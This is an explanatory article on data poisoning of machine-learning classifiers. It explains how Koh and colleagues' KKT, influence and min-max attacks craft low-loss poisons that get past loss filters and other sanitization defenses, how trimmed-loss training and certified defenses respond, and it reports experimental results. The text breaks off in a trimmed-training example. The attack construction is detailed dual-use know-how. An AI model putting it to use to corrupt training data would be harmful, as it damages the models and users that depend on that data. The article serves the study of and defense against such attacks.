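# Adaptive and low-loss data poisons, and the training defenses they defeat

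## What is data poisoning, and why do defenders look at the training loss?

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a machine-learning model's training data to change how the finished model behaves. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term for any attack in which an adversary inserts or modifies training samples. Such a sample is usually called a poison. In an evasion attack, the attacker instead alters an input to a model already in use.

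The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. Since then, developers have begun building models from data that nobody has checked, much of it from anonymous sources on the web. An attacker can tamper with this data cheaply. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, Carlini and colleagues showed that buying expired web domains would have given an adversary control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

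### Loss and gradient

A classifier has parameters $\theta$, which training adjusts, and it sees examples that pair an input $x$ with a label $y$. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ gives each example a number that is small when the model's output agrees with the label and large when it does not. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $n$ examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

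Neural networks that classify images mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. If a photograph is labeled "automobile" and the model gives that label a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y\theta^\top x)$, for simpler linear classifiers with labels of $+1$ and $-1$. The hinge loss is zero for any point far enough on the correct side of the decision boundary, and it grows linearly as the point moves toward the wrong side and beyond.

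An example's gradient, $\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$, holds one number per parameter: how fast that example's loss would rise if the parameter went up a little. Training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. At each step the computer draws a batch of $N$ examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters by a step size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

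A poison affects the model only through this sum, where its gradient competes with the gradients of all the clean examples.

Examples with higher loss tend to have larger gradients, and so change the model more during training. Under cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks toward zero as the model's predicted probability for the label approaches one, so an example the model already fits has little effect. But loss alone doesn't determine the size of the gradient. Under the hinge loss, a point just short of the margin has almost zero loss, yet its gradient is as large as it would be if the point were badly misclassified. In a linear model, an input with large feature values also produces a larger gradient than one with small values at the same degree of misfit.

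### What attackers want

Researchers sort poisoning attacks by their goal. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model misclassify one chosen test input without modifying that input. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of VenoMave, which makes a speech recognizer misrecognize one particular digit spoken by one particular person.

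A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The standard example is a 2017 street-sign classifier that recognizes stop signs correctly but labels them as speed limit signs when they have a small yellow sticker on them. To plant the behavior, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and gives them the label that the trigger should produce. The attacker must be able to both poison the training data and later place the trigger on a real input.

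Availability poisoning, also called "indiscriminate" or "untargeted" poisoning, lowers a model's overall accuracy on test data. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an email filter, by getting messages full of ordinary business vocabulary into its training set with the label "spam". The filter then gave legitimate mail high spam scores, and people switch off a filter that hides real mail.

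*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates all three goals with a sign classifier. Availability poisons rotate the whole boundary between stop signs and speed limits. Targeted poisons bend the boundary around a single stop sign and leave the rest almost unchanged. With a backdoor, clean signs stay on the correct side of the boundary and only signs with the trigger cross it. Routine accuracy checks usually reveal availability attacks, as NIST notes, but a model with a backdoor or a single targeted error can pass them. For targeted and backdoor attacks, researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials, or of triggered inputs, in which the attacker gets the intended output.

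Data owners sometimes poison their own data to deter others from taking it. Unlearnable examples are data that the owner perturbs before release so that models trained on them perform badly on clean data. Goldblum and colleagues describe how a social-media company could alter its users' pictures to keep competitors from training on them. This is technically availability poisoning, regardless of the motive.

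### How much the attacker may change

Some attackers add new points and leave existing data alone. Koh and colleagues model the contest this way: the attacker sees $n$ clean points and contributes $\epsilon n$ more, with any content that is valid for the domain, such as whole-number word counts in an email. The limit on such an attacker is the poison fraction, the share of the training set under the attacker's control. (With $\epsilon$ at 3% of the clean data, the share of the combined set is slightly lower, about 2.9%.)

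Other attackers perturb existing training examples. An image $x$ becomes $x + \delta$, and the poison budget $\varepsilon_{poi}$ caps the size of $\delta$, usually pixel by pixel. On the common scale where each color value runs from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses a formal threat model with separate limits on changes to features and changes to labels. The model describes a clean-label attack when the label limit is zero and label flipping when the feature limit is zero.

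A clean-label poison is a slightly altered example whose label still looks right to a person. Attackers accept this restriction partly because they often do not control the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-analysis service, but the service's own antivirus tools label it. Clean-label poisons can also get past a reviewer who would notice a car labeled "airplane", if the changes are small enough. Goldblum and colleagues complained in 2020 that many attacks described as clean-label used perturbations large enough to see.

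Attacks with a smaller budget generally need to poison a larger fraction of the data. Availability attacks on deep networks that make only small changes to each image have tended to need nearly the whole training set. Cinà and colleagues regard this requirement as unrealistic, and it is unsurprising that poisoning works when the attacker controls most of the data. The objection is weaker for unlearnable examples, where the poisoner owns the images, though one owner's images seldom make up someone else's entire training set.

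Whatever the limits, the attacker faces an optimization problem with another one nested inside it. For an availability attack on clean training data $D_c$, the attacker picks poisons $D_p$ to solve

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(\hat{\theta};\, D_{test}) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p)$$

Here $L(\theta; D)$ is the average loss over a dataset $D$. The inner line is the victim's ordinary training run. Scoring one candidate set of poisons exactly would require training a model on it, and computing exact gradients through the inner problem takes too much compute for networks of modern size. Practical attacks therefore approximate this formula. Many use a surrogate model, which the attacker trains to predict how the victim's model will respond.

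### Why a poison should be hard to fit

Suppose a photograph of a car gets into CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, with the label "airplane". Thousands of other cars in the set are labeled "automobile". Every training step that improves the model on those cars also makes "automobile" more likely for this one, which raises its loss. Training on the mislabeled photograph has the opposite effect, but it is only one image among thousands. After a few passes through the data, the model has a low loss on the correctly labeled cars and a high loss on the mislabeled one.

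Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, checked whether real networks behave like this. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, once at random and once by a systematic rule, and tested it on its own training images after each pass. In both runs, the early models were more accurate on the correctly labeled images than on the mislabeled ones. A third run, with 250 backdoor images, showed the same gap. The gap can shrink later in training, because a large network can eventually memorize its bad labels, and their loss then falls as well. The labeling errors were also not chosen by an adversary, and the backdoor attack was not designed to keep the loss on its images low.

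Defenders extend their reasoning from labeling mistakes to deliberate attacks by arguing that an effective poison must differ from the clean data, because otherwise it would teach the model nothing new. Cinà and colleagues give this as the rationale for removing suspicious points before training, and Koh and colleagues attribute the same reasoning to the defenders whose methods they set out to break. That much is reasonable, but defenders then assume that the model will fit a point badly if it differs from the rest. A model can fit an unusual point well, and whether it does depends on the other points in the training set, some of which the attacker also chose.

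### Four defenses

A loss filter trains a model on the full dataset, removes the points with the highest loss (for example, the top 5% of each class), and retrains on the rest. Because the first model is trained on the poisons too, they influence the losses that determine which points the filter removes.

Trimmed-loss training makes the selection part of training itself. The defender guesses a fraction $\alpha$ of the data to trust and looks for the parameters and the subset $S$ that fit each other best:

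$$\min_{\theta}\; \min_{S:\,|S| = \lfloor \alpha n \rfloor}\; \sum_{i \in S} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

An exact solution is intractable in general, even for linear regression, so Shen and Sanghavi alternate between selecting the $\alpha n$ points with the lowest current loss and refitting the model on them. Each round selects from the full set, so a point rejected in one round can return in the next.

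A robust loss function keeps every point but limits the influence of those the model fits badly. The idea comes from robust statistics, which dates back to the work of John Tukey and Peter Huber in the 1960s. Under squared error, a point's influence grows in proportion to its distance from the model's prediction, while under Huber's loss it stops growing beyond a set distance.

Adversarial training is an older relative that belongs here more loosely. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, developed it against evasion, and wrote it as a minimization with a maximization inside:

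$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{adv}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

For each training input, the inner step searches for the perturbation within the adversarial-training budget $\varepsilon_{adv}$ that most increases the current model's loss. In practice, it nudges the pixels several times in the direction that increases the loss and clips the result back into the permitted range. The outer step then updates the parameters on these worst-case inputs, with their original labels.

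The attacker fixes one perturbation before training begins, within $\varepsilon_{poi}$, while the defender recomputes a separate one throughout training, within $\varepsilon_{adv}$. Adversarial training keeps all the data, whereas a loss filter treats high loss as a warning sign and discards examples that show it. The defender's perturbations raise the loss on purpose, and the model is trained to reduce it. Defenders who use this method against poisons hope that a model trained to ignore small changes to its inputs will also ignore the attacker's. NIST lists its usual drawbacks as lower accuracy on clean data and considerable extra computation.

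### What the attacker knows

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it must pass. An attacker may also know the training data, the model's architecture and the training procedure, which includes the loss function and settings such as the step size. NIST uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, "black-box" for one with little or none, and "gray-box" for anything in between. In targeted attacks, it also matters whether the attacker has the exact test input. Cinà and colleagues point out that many published attacks assume this, and that they may fail on a photograph of the same subject taken in different light.

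Koh and colleagues assume the attacker has the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. They concede that a real attacker may have less. They make this assumption for the reason security engineers usually give, that a defense relying on secrecy fails once somebody discovers it.

An attacker who doesn't know the defense can still succeed. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), the attacker knows the data, the features, the model and its objective, but not which defense the victim uses, and designs the attack to favor inconspicuous poisons. These poisons got past existing defenses for models that predict numbers, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one. An attacker who knows that the victim will discard, trim or discount high-loss examples can target the defense more precisely by requiring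 every poison to have low loss. Koh and colleagues showed in 2018 that such poisons exist for linear classifiers. What happens to these defenses, and to the much larger networks that now depend on them, when the poisons have ordinary loss?

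## How can poisoned points have low loss and still damage the model?

A loss filter scores each point with a model that the poisons have already helped to train. Koh and colleagues exploited that weakness in 2018. Their attacker first chooses a bad model that they want the defender to learn, then searches for points that this model fits well and that, once added to the clean data, make it the best fit to the combined data. If the search succeeds, the poisons have ordinary losses when the filter computes them.

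The experiments use linear classifiers, mostly support vector machines (SVMs), which minimize the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. Four of the datasets have two classes. Enron contains spam and legitimate emails, and IMDB contains positive and negative reviews. Both represent a text by how often each word occurs. MNIST-1-7 contains handwritten ones and sevens. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, each of which a neural network has converted into 2,048 numbers. The attacker may add points numbering at most 3% of the clean training set.

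### The defender's procedure

Every defense in the experiments follows the loss filter's routine, with different ways of scoring the points. The defender fits a detector to all the data, discards the 5% of each class with the highest scores and retrains on what remains, $D_{san}$:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{|D_{san}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{san}} L(\theta, x, y)$$

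The first term is regularization, which penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Enron has 4,137 training emails, so the attacker adds about 124 and the defender throws out about 213.

Koh and colleagues tried five detectors:

| Detector | What it computes from the data | Which points it removes |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | The mean of each class | Those far from their own class mean |
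| Slab | The same two means | Those far from their class mean along the line that joins the two means |
| SVD | A low-dimensional subspace that holds nearly all of the data | Those with a large component outside the subspace |
| k-NN | Distances between all points | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbor |
| Loss filter | A classifier trained on everything | Those with the highest loss |

With $D = D_c \cup D_p$ for the combined data, the loss filter's classifier $\beta$ and its score are

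$$\beta = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(\theta, x, y), \qquad s_\beta(x,y) = L(\beta, x, y)$$

For a linear model, the loss filter resembles the slab detector, which also measures how far a point lies along one direction. The slab detector computes that direction from the two class means, while the loss filter uses the direction learned in training.

Because the attacker doesn't know which detector the defender will use, the researchers ran all five detectors separately against each set of poisons and scored the attack by the lowest resulting test error. An attack that got past four detectors but failed badly against the fifth would score poorly.

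### Why the obvious attacks fail

Earlier attacks mostly ignored defenses, and none of those tested got past these five detectors. The standard method of the time moved each poison along the gradient that most increased test loss. It could not push test error on Enron above about 10%, even after the researchers confined its poisons to the region that the L2 and slab detectors accept.

Searching for low-loss poisons round by round stalls against the loss filter. In each round, the attacker trains a model, searches for harmful points that have low loss under it, and adds them to the training data. But Koh and colleagues observe that poisons with low loss under the current model cannot move that model by much. A similar loop works against the L2 and slab detectors because 3% of the data can hardly move a class mean, so the detectors' rules stay nearly fixed between rounds.

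A short calculation shows why. Let $\theta_c$ be the model that the defender would learn from clean data alone and $\hat{\theta}$ the model learned with the poisons included, and leave regularization aside. Since $\hat{\theta}$ has the lowest total loss on the combined data, it does at least as well there as $\theta_c$ does:

$$L(\hat{\theta}; D_c) + \epsilon L(\hat{\theta}; D_p) \;\le\; L(\theta_c; D_c) + \epsilon L(\theta_c; D_p)$$

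Rearranging gives a limit on the damage:

$$L(\hat{\theta}; D_c) - L(\theta_c; D_c) \;\le\; \epsilon\,\big[\,L(\theta_c; D_p) - L(\hat{\theta}; D_p)\,\big]$$

The left side is how much worse the poisoned model fits the clean data than the clean model does. The right side is $\epsilon$ times the drop in the poisons' average loss from the clean model to the poisoned one. Suppose the attacker keeps every poison's loss at $\theta_c$ below 0.25. With 3% poison, the average loss on the clean data can then rise by at most 0.0075. Another round, starting from the new model, can add at most another 0.0075.

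By the same inequality, an attacker who wants to raise the average clean loss by 0.3 with 3% poison needs the poisons' average loss to fall by at least 10 from the clean model to the poisoned one. Because the hinge loss is never negative, the poisons' average loss under the clean model must be at least 10, and a point with a loss of 10 lies far on the wrong side of the boundary. The same points can still fit well under the poisoned model. A defender who had $\theta_c$ could pick them out immediately, but wouldn't need a filter. The loss filter is limited to losses under the poisoned model, which can be low for these points.

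### Decoy parameters and the KKT attack

The attacker now faces a circular problem, because whether a poison passes the filter depends on $\hat{\theta}$, and $\hat{\theta}$ depends on the poisons. Koh and colleagues avoid this by choosing in advance the model they want the defender to learn. Its parameters, which they call the decoy parameters, $\theta_{decoy}$, have high error on the test set and low loss on the clean training data. If the decoy fitted the clean data badly, some other model would have a lower loss on the combined set, and the defender would learn that one instead.

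Their recipe for finding a decoy is quick:

1. Train $\theta_c$ on the clean data.
2. Take the test points whose loss under $\theta_c$ is above some threshold $\gamma$, and flip their labels.
3. Add $r$ copies of these flipped points, $D_{flip}$, to the clean data and train again. The result is $\theta_{decoy}$.

Training on flipped test points should produce a model that errs on the test set. An argument like the one above suggests that the decoy still fits the clean data nearly as well as $\theta_c$ does:

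$$L(\theta_{decoy}; D_c) \;\le\; L(\theta_c; D_c) + \frac{|D_{flip}|}{|D_c|}\, L(\theta_c; D_{flip})$$

The last term should be small because there are few flipped points, and $\theta_c$ already fitted them badly under their true labels, so it tends to agree with the flipped labels. The researchers present this as an informal argument, and in practice they try many decoys. For Enron they generated 99 by varying $\gamma$ and $r$, dropped any for which another candidate had both higher test error and lower training loss, and attacked with the remaining 48.

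With a decoy in hand, the attacker can write the loss filter down as an ordinary constraint. Each poison $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$ must satisfy

$$L(\theta_{decoy}, \tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) < \tau_{\tilde{y}}$$

where $\tau_{\tilde{y}}$ is the loss at which the attacker expects the filter to start discarding points of that class. If the attack works, the filter's own model will be close to $\theta_{decoy}$, and the poisons will have low loss under it as well.

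What remains is to make the defender learn the decoy. For a strictly convex loss there is exactly one best model, and it is the one at which the gradient of the total training loss is zero. The poisons therefore have to satisfy

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \nabla_\theta L(\theta_{decoy}, x, y) \;+\; \sum_{(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})\in D_p} \nabla_\theta L(\theta_{decoy}, \tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) \;=\; 0$$

This is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) optimality condition, and it gives the KKT attack its name. The first sum doesn't involve the poisons, so the attacker computes it once. The poisons' gradients have to cancel it. Writing $g$ for the average gradient of the clean data at the decoy, the attacker solves

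$$\min_{D_p}\; \Big\| \, g + \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})\in D_p} \nabla_\theta L(\theta_{decoy}, \tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) \Big\|_2^2$$

over poisons that pass the L2, slab and loss constraints. A minimum of zero means that the defender will learn exactly the decoy. The nested problem from the general formula for poisoning has disappeared, because the attacker no longer has to retrain a model to score each candidate.

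For an SVM the problem becomes simpler still. The hinge loss of a point inside the margin has the gradient $-yx$, whatever the size of the loss. The attacker needs only one location per class, $\tilde{x}_+$ and $\tilde{x}_-$, for reasons given below, and puts shares $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ of the poison there. The objective, with regularization included, is

$$\min_{\tilde{x}_+,\,\tilde{x}_-}\; \big\|\, g - \epsilon_+\tilde{x}_+ + \epsilon_-\tilde{x}_- + \lambda\theta_{decoy} \,\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \theta_{decoy}^\top \tilde{x}_+ \le 1, \;\; \theta_{decoy}^\top \tilde{x}_- \ge -1$$

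The two added conditions keep the poisons at or inside the margin, because a point beyond it has zero gradient and doesn't affect the model. The loss constraint keeps them from going too far inside. The poisons therefore lie in a narrow band just inside the margin, where they have small losses but full-sized gradients. For a fixed split between the classes, finding them is a convex problem that a standard solver handles quickly. The researchers tried seven splits.

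There are only 3% as many poisons as clean points, so the poisons' average gradient has to be about 33 times as long as $g$. This is easier to reach near a good fit, where many clean points have zero gradient and the others partly cancel, so $g$ is short. The attacker can also align the poisons' gradients. Each poison's gradient is as long as its feature vector, and the L2 detector limits that length only loosely when there are thousands of features.

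The attack doesn't have to reach its decoy. With 3% poison, aiming for an ambitious decoy and falling slightly short sometimes did more damage than reaching a modest one exactly.

The filter always discards the 5% of each class with the highest loss, so if all the poisons fall below the cutoff, it discards only clean data. The attack isn't designed to exploit this, but the researchers note that a cleverer attacker might place poisons so that the filter removes especially useful clean points.

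### Why two distinct points are enough

Identical poisoned points are often harder to detect in a group than a single unusual point is. This is clearest for the k-NN detector, because a poisoned point with enough copies nearby is close to its neighbors by definition. The SVD detector tends to include a large cluster in its subspace. For the loss filter, fitting a cluster reduces the model's total training loss more than fitting one isolated point, because a model that fits one copy fits them all.

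Koh and colleagues prove that clustering the poisons doesn't weaken the attack on two-class SVMs and logistic regression if the set of points the defender would accept is convex for each class, meaning that any point on the line between two acceptable points is also acceptable. Under this condition, any model that an attacker can produce with $m$ poisons can also be produced with at most $m$ poisons at only two distinct locations, one per class.

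The proof for an SVM relies on the fact that poisons affect the trained model only through the sum of their gradients. If $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the positive poisons inside the margin, their gradients sum to $-(x_1 + \dots + x_k) = -k\bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is their average. So $k$ copies of $\bar{x}$ contribute the same sum. Convexity guarantees that $\bar{x}$ is acceptable, and it lies inside the margin because all the points it averages do. The attacker can drop any poison beyond the margin, since its gradient is zero. A poison exactly on the margin may count as a fraction of a copy, which the theorem allows. The same reasoning covers the negative class. With $m$ classes instead of two, $m(m-1)$ distinct points suffice.

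The theorem treats the acceptable set as fixed, although a real detector refits when the poisons change. Refitting should mostly help the attacker here, since clusters look more normal than scattered points. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy to evade this.

This kind of noise is unavoidable with emails because word counts must be whole numbers. The attacker optimizes with fractional counts, then randomly rounds each one up or down in a way that preserves the average. Rounding scatters the copies and moves them farther from the class mean. To compensate, the attacker allows for the extra distance during optimization and repeats each rounded email two or three times.

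### The influence and min-max attacks

The influence attack has no decoy. It moves the poisons uphill on the test loss, using an estimate of how the trained model would respond to a small change in each one:

$$\frac{\partial L(\hat{\theta}; D_{test})}{\partial \tilde{x}} = -\,\nabla_\theta L(\hat{\theta}; D_{test})^\top H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial^2 L(\hat{\theta}, \tilde{x}, \tilde{y})}{\partial \theta\, \partial \tilde{x}}$$

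Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. After each step, the attacker moves the poison back to the nearest point that the L2 and slab detectors accept. Working with $H^{-1}$ at every step is slow, and the search can stop at a poor local optimum. The attack also cannot force the poisons to have low loss. It clusters them at two points, and their loss is low only if the model fits them, which the researchers admit depends partly on luck.

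The min-max attack adapts an algorithm from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017). The original algorithm repeatedly finds the acceptable point with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the poison set, and updates the model on the clean data and that point. When the attacker controls little data, this tends to pick points that the model never learns to fit, so their loss stays high and the loss filter removes them. In the 2018 tests on Enron, the original algorithm reached only 10.0% test error against the loss filter.

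Koh and colleagues fixed the attack by adding one constraint, that each poison's loss under the decoy be at most 0.25. The algorithm now looks for points with high loss under the current model and low loss under the decoy. The damage inequality requires both properties, and adding such points drives the model toward the decoy. Unlike the KKT attack, this attack chooses the balance between classes automatically, so it extends to more than two classes. On the full ten-digit MNIST, 3% poison raised test error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss filter.

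### Why dimension helps the attacker

A toy problem shows how a point can have an unremarkable loss and still move a model a long way. Let the model be an estimate $\theta$ of the mean of some $d$-dimensional data, with squared loss $\|x - \theta\|_2^2$. The clean data have mean zero and variance one in every direction. The best estimate is the average of the training points, and the average loss of a clean point under it is

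$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2 = d$$

with each coordinate contributing one unit.

The attacker places every poison at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean, along the first axis. Each poison's loss is $(\sqrt{d})^2 = d$, the same as an average clean point's. If the poisons make up 3% of the training set, they move the estimate by $0.03\sqrt{d}$. In one dimension the shift is 0.03, which hardly matters. With $d = 5{,}116$, the number of word features in Enron, it is about 2.1, or more than two standard deviations of the clean data along that axis. After refitting, the poisons' loss falls to about $0.94d$ while the average clean loss rises very slightly, so a loss filter would rank the poisons as better than average.

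A clean point's loss is the sum of many small deviations in all directions, and the attacker puts the same total into one direction. No clean point would plausibly lie 71 standard deviations out along a single axis, but the loss doesn't reveal this because it measures only the total. A defender who measured the variance along the first axis would find about 150 instead of the expected 1. Sever, another defense from 2018, applies a related idea to gradients. In the toy problem the damage inequality still holds, but it is of little use to the defender because the average loss is now 5,116 instead of close to zero.

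The example illustrates the role of dimension but does not model the spam data. Word counts in that data are whole numbers and mostly zero, their variances differ widely, and the classifier uses a different loss.

### Results from 2018

With 3% poison, the strongest attack raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. For each attack by Koh and colleagues, the table gives the error under whichever of the five detectors defended best.

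| Attack | Approach to the loss filter | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Clusters the poisons | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | Low loss under the decoy | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | Low loss under the decoy | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The times come from runs against the L2 detector alone. Of the three attacks, only the influence attack used a graphics processor. The KKT attack's speed lets it try dozens of decoys and keep the best. Its two-step design also made it feasible on IMDB, which has about six times as many training examples as Enron and 17 times as many features.

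With only 1% poison, the influence attack raised the model's error on the Enron dataset from 3% to 13%. Choosing the poisoned points' features was essential. An attack that copied real test examples and changed only their labels was far weaker.

The detectors failed to different degrees. The loss filter reduced the influence attack's result on Enron by a few percentage points, mostly because of rounding. If the optimizer assigns a word 0.01 occurrences, rounding will occasionally produce one whole occurrence, and if that word has a large weight, the email's loss jumps. The slab detector also reduced the attack's result by a few points on each dataset. The L2 detector was essential, because without some limit on distance an attacker can change a linear model almost at will. The k-NN and SVD detectors contributed almost nothing.

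On MNIST-1-7, the influence attack barely changed the test error. Dogfish fell in between, going from 1% to 8% with 3% poison.

### Why some datasets resisted

Steinhardt and colleagues had largely predicted this pattern a year earlier. They wanted a guarantee against every possible attack within the rules, because surviving a list of known attacks says little about the next one. Their certificate rests on an upper bound that anyone can compute for any model $\theta$:

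$$U(\theta) = L(\theta; D_c) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} L(\theta, x, y)$$

$F$ is the set of points that the detectors accept. The bound adds the model's loss on the clean data to $\epsilon$ times the highest loss that any acceptable point could have. The defender learns the model with the lowest combined loss, so that loss cannot exceed $U(\theta)$ for any $\theta$. A single model is therefore enough to certify a dataset if it fits the clean data well and no acceptable point has a very high loss under it. Setting $\theta = \theta_c$ gives the damage inequality again, with the poisons at the highest loss an acceptable point can have.

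Minimizing $U(\theta)$ step by step tightens the upper bound. Each step finds the worst acceptable point for the current model, and the collected points form a real attack. That attack gives a lower bound on the worst case, so if the two bounds are close, no attack can do much better on this measure.

The certificates are approximate. They apply to training loss, which approximates test loss only if the model generalizes well. They also assume that the defender discards no clean points, and they cover only the L2 and slab detectors. As of 2018, it was an open question whether the method could be extended to include a loss filter.

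Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an idealized filter that uses the true class means. On MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, the bound stayed below 0.1 even with 30% poison, and test error under their attack never exceeded 4%. On IMDB, 3% poison raised test error from 12% to 23% despite the filter. In their illustrations, the filter also had a much stricter cutoff than the later 5%, keeping only about 70% of the clean data.

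The difference comes from the geometry of the two datasets. Ones and sevens form two compact groups with a wide gap, and an image has only 784 pixels. A point close enough to the sevens to pass as a seven can't be far on the wrong side of a sensible boundary, so the second term of $U$ stays small. In IMDB, the two class means are close together, and most of the 89,527 features are irrelevant to whether a review is favorable. Each irrelevant feature increases a review's typical distance from its class mean without helping to separate the classes, so the L2 detector has to allow a larger radius. The attacker can use that whole radius to move points along the few directions that matter, much as in the toy problem. Koh and colleagues offered the same explanation in 2018, but called it speculation and left open what makes a dataset easy to attack.

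A realistic filter has to estimate the class means from poisoned data, which weakens its guarantee. On MNIST-1-7, the filter still protected the model at up to 5% poison, but at 30% an attack raised test error to 37%. The attacker put nearly all the poison at one spot, which pulled a class mean toward it and rotated the slab until the filter treated points there as normal. Few attackers control 30% of a training set, so the result at 5% is more relevant.

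### What the attacker has to get right

The 2018 figures are partly due to the attacker's knowledge of the test set, since the decoys come from flipped test points. By 2022 the same researchers had also run the attacks on Enron using the training data in place of the test data. Error fell from 18.3% to 10.9% for the influence attack, from 22.6% to 16.5% for the KKT attack, and from 23.7% to 19.0% for the min-max attack. Even without the test set, the KKT and min-max attacks, which use decoys, raised error to more than five times the original 3%.

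The loss filter was the most sensitive of the five detectors to the attacker's mistaken assumptions about the defender's training. In one test, Koh and colleagues had the defender train with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent instead of solving for the exact optimum. In another, the defender used logistic loss while the attacker planned for hinge loss. The poisons still did their damage against the other four detectors, but the loss filter prevented much of it. The poisons are designed to have low loss under one particular model, so a defender who ends up with a different model may fit them badly. The researchers advise attackers to leave a safety margin by aiming for a lower loss than the filter requires. Unpredictable training gives a defender some protection, but it is unclear how much it would help against an attacker who expects it.

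Stronger regularization generally made the damage worse in the Enron experiments, even though it limits how far any single point can move the model. The attacker planned for $\lambda = 0.09$, while the defender's setting ranged from 0.009 to 0.9. With the L2 detector in place, test error mostly rose as regularization got stronger, and the influence attack caused less than 10% error at the weakest setting. A heavily regularized model is not flexible enough to fit both a small group of poisons and the clean data, so it loses more accuracy on the clean data than a more flexible model does when it fits the poisons.

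The advice to regularize less has exceptions. The min-max attack still reached 22% with the weakest regularization. With the loss filter, stronger regularization sometimes helped, because it moved the model away from the one the attacker had planned for and exposed some of the poisons to the filter. In 2019, Demontis and colleagues found the opposite relationship in image classifiers with few training examples and no filter.

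None of the poisons had to deceive a person. An email with the right word counts may contain no grammatical sentences and have a plainly wrong label. Assuming that nobody checks the data is fair for a system that takes in more than anyone could read, but not for one where somebody looks at what the filter lets through.

The KKT attack also depends on the training loss having a single lowest point, which isn't guaranteed for neural networks. Poisons that work for one random starting point may fail for another, and the condition that gradients sum to zero no longer identifies the model that training will find. Koh and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on neural networks. Later attacks on deep networks still controlled the poisons' gradients but no longer tried to choose in advance the exact model that training would produce.

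For linear models, the researchers attributed much of the damage to the loss function. If a defender could minimize the number of training mistakes, an attacker with a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data could add at most $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ to the error on the training set, or about 3.1% at $\epsilon = 3\%$, because each poison would count as at most one mistake. Hinge and logistic losses are unbounded, so a poison far on the wrong side of the clean model's boundary can count for as much as ten or twenty ordinary mistakes, and training will misclassify many clean points to fit it. A bounded loss would limit this effect, but it would not be convex, so the attacker could try to steer training into a bad local minimum.

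## Do trimmed training and robust loss functions stop low-loss poisons?

A loss filter scores the data once, with a model that the poisons have already influenced. Trimmed-loss training repeats the scoring as the model changes. The selection improves as the model does, but if the model fits the poisons, they will be selected again in the next round.

### Trimmed training and its starting point

Shen and Sanghavi call their version iterative trimmed loss minimization. It alternates between selecting the lowest-loss points and refitting the model on them, and it can start from a model trained on all the data. With neural networks, they start each round from fresh random parameters so the procedure is less likely to get stuck. They also cut training short in the early rounds, before the network can memorize bad labels.

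Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, designed a similar defense called TRIM for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. TRIM alternates between the same two steps, but it starts from a random subset of the data and stops when the loss on the selected points no longer changes.

A small example shows how much the starting point matters. A defender fits a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, with squared loss. Eight clean points lie at $(1, 1)$, and the attacker adds two poisons at $(5, -5)$. The clean points are fit exactly by $\theta = 1$ and the poisons by $\theta = -1$. The defender knows there are two poisons and keeps the eight points with the lowest loss.

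| Points in the first fit | Fitted $\theta$ | Loss of each clean point | Loss of each poison | Points kept next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clean | 1.00 | 0 | 100 | Eight clean |
| Seven clean, one poison | −0.56 | 2.44 | 4.79 | Eight clean |
| Six clean, two poisons | −0.79 | 3.19 | 1.15 | Six clean, two poisons |
| All ten | −0.72 | 2.97 | 1.90 | Six clean, two poisons |

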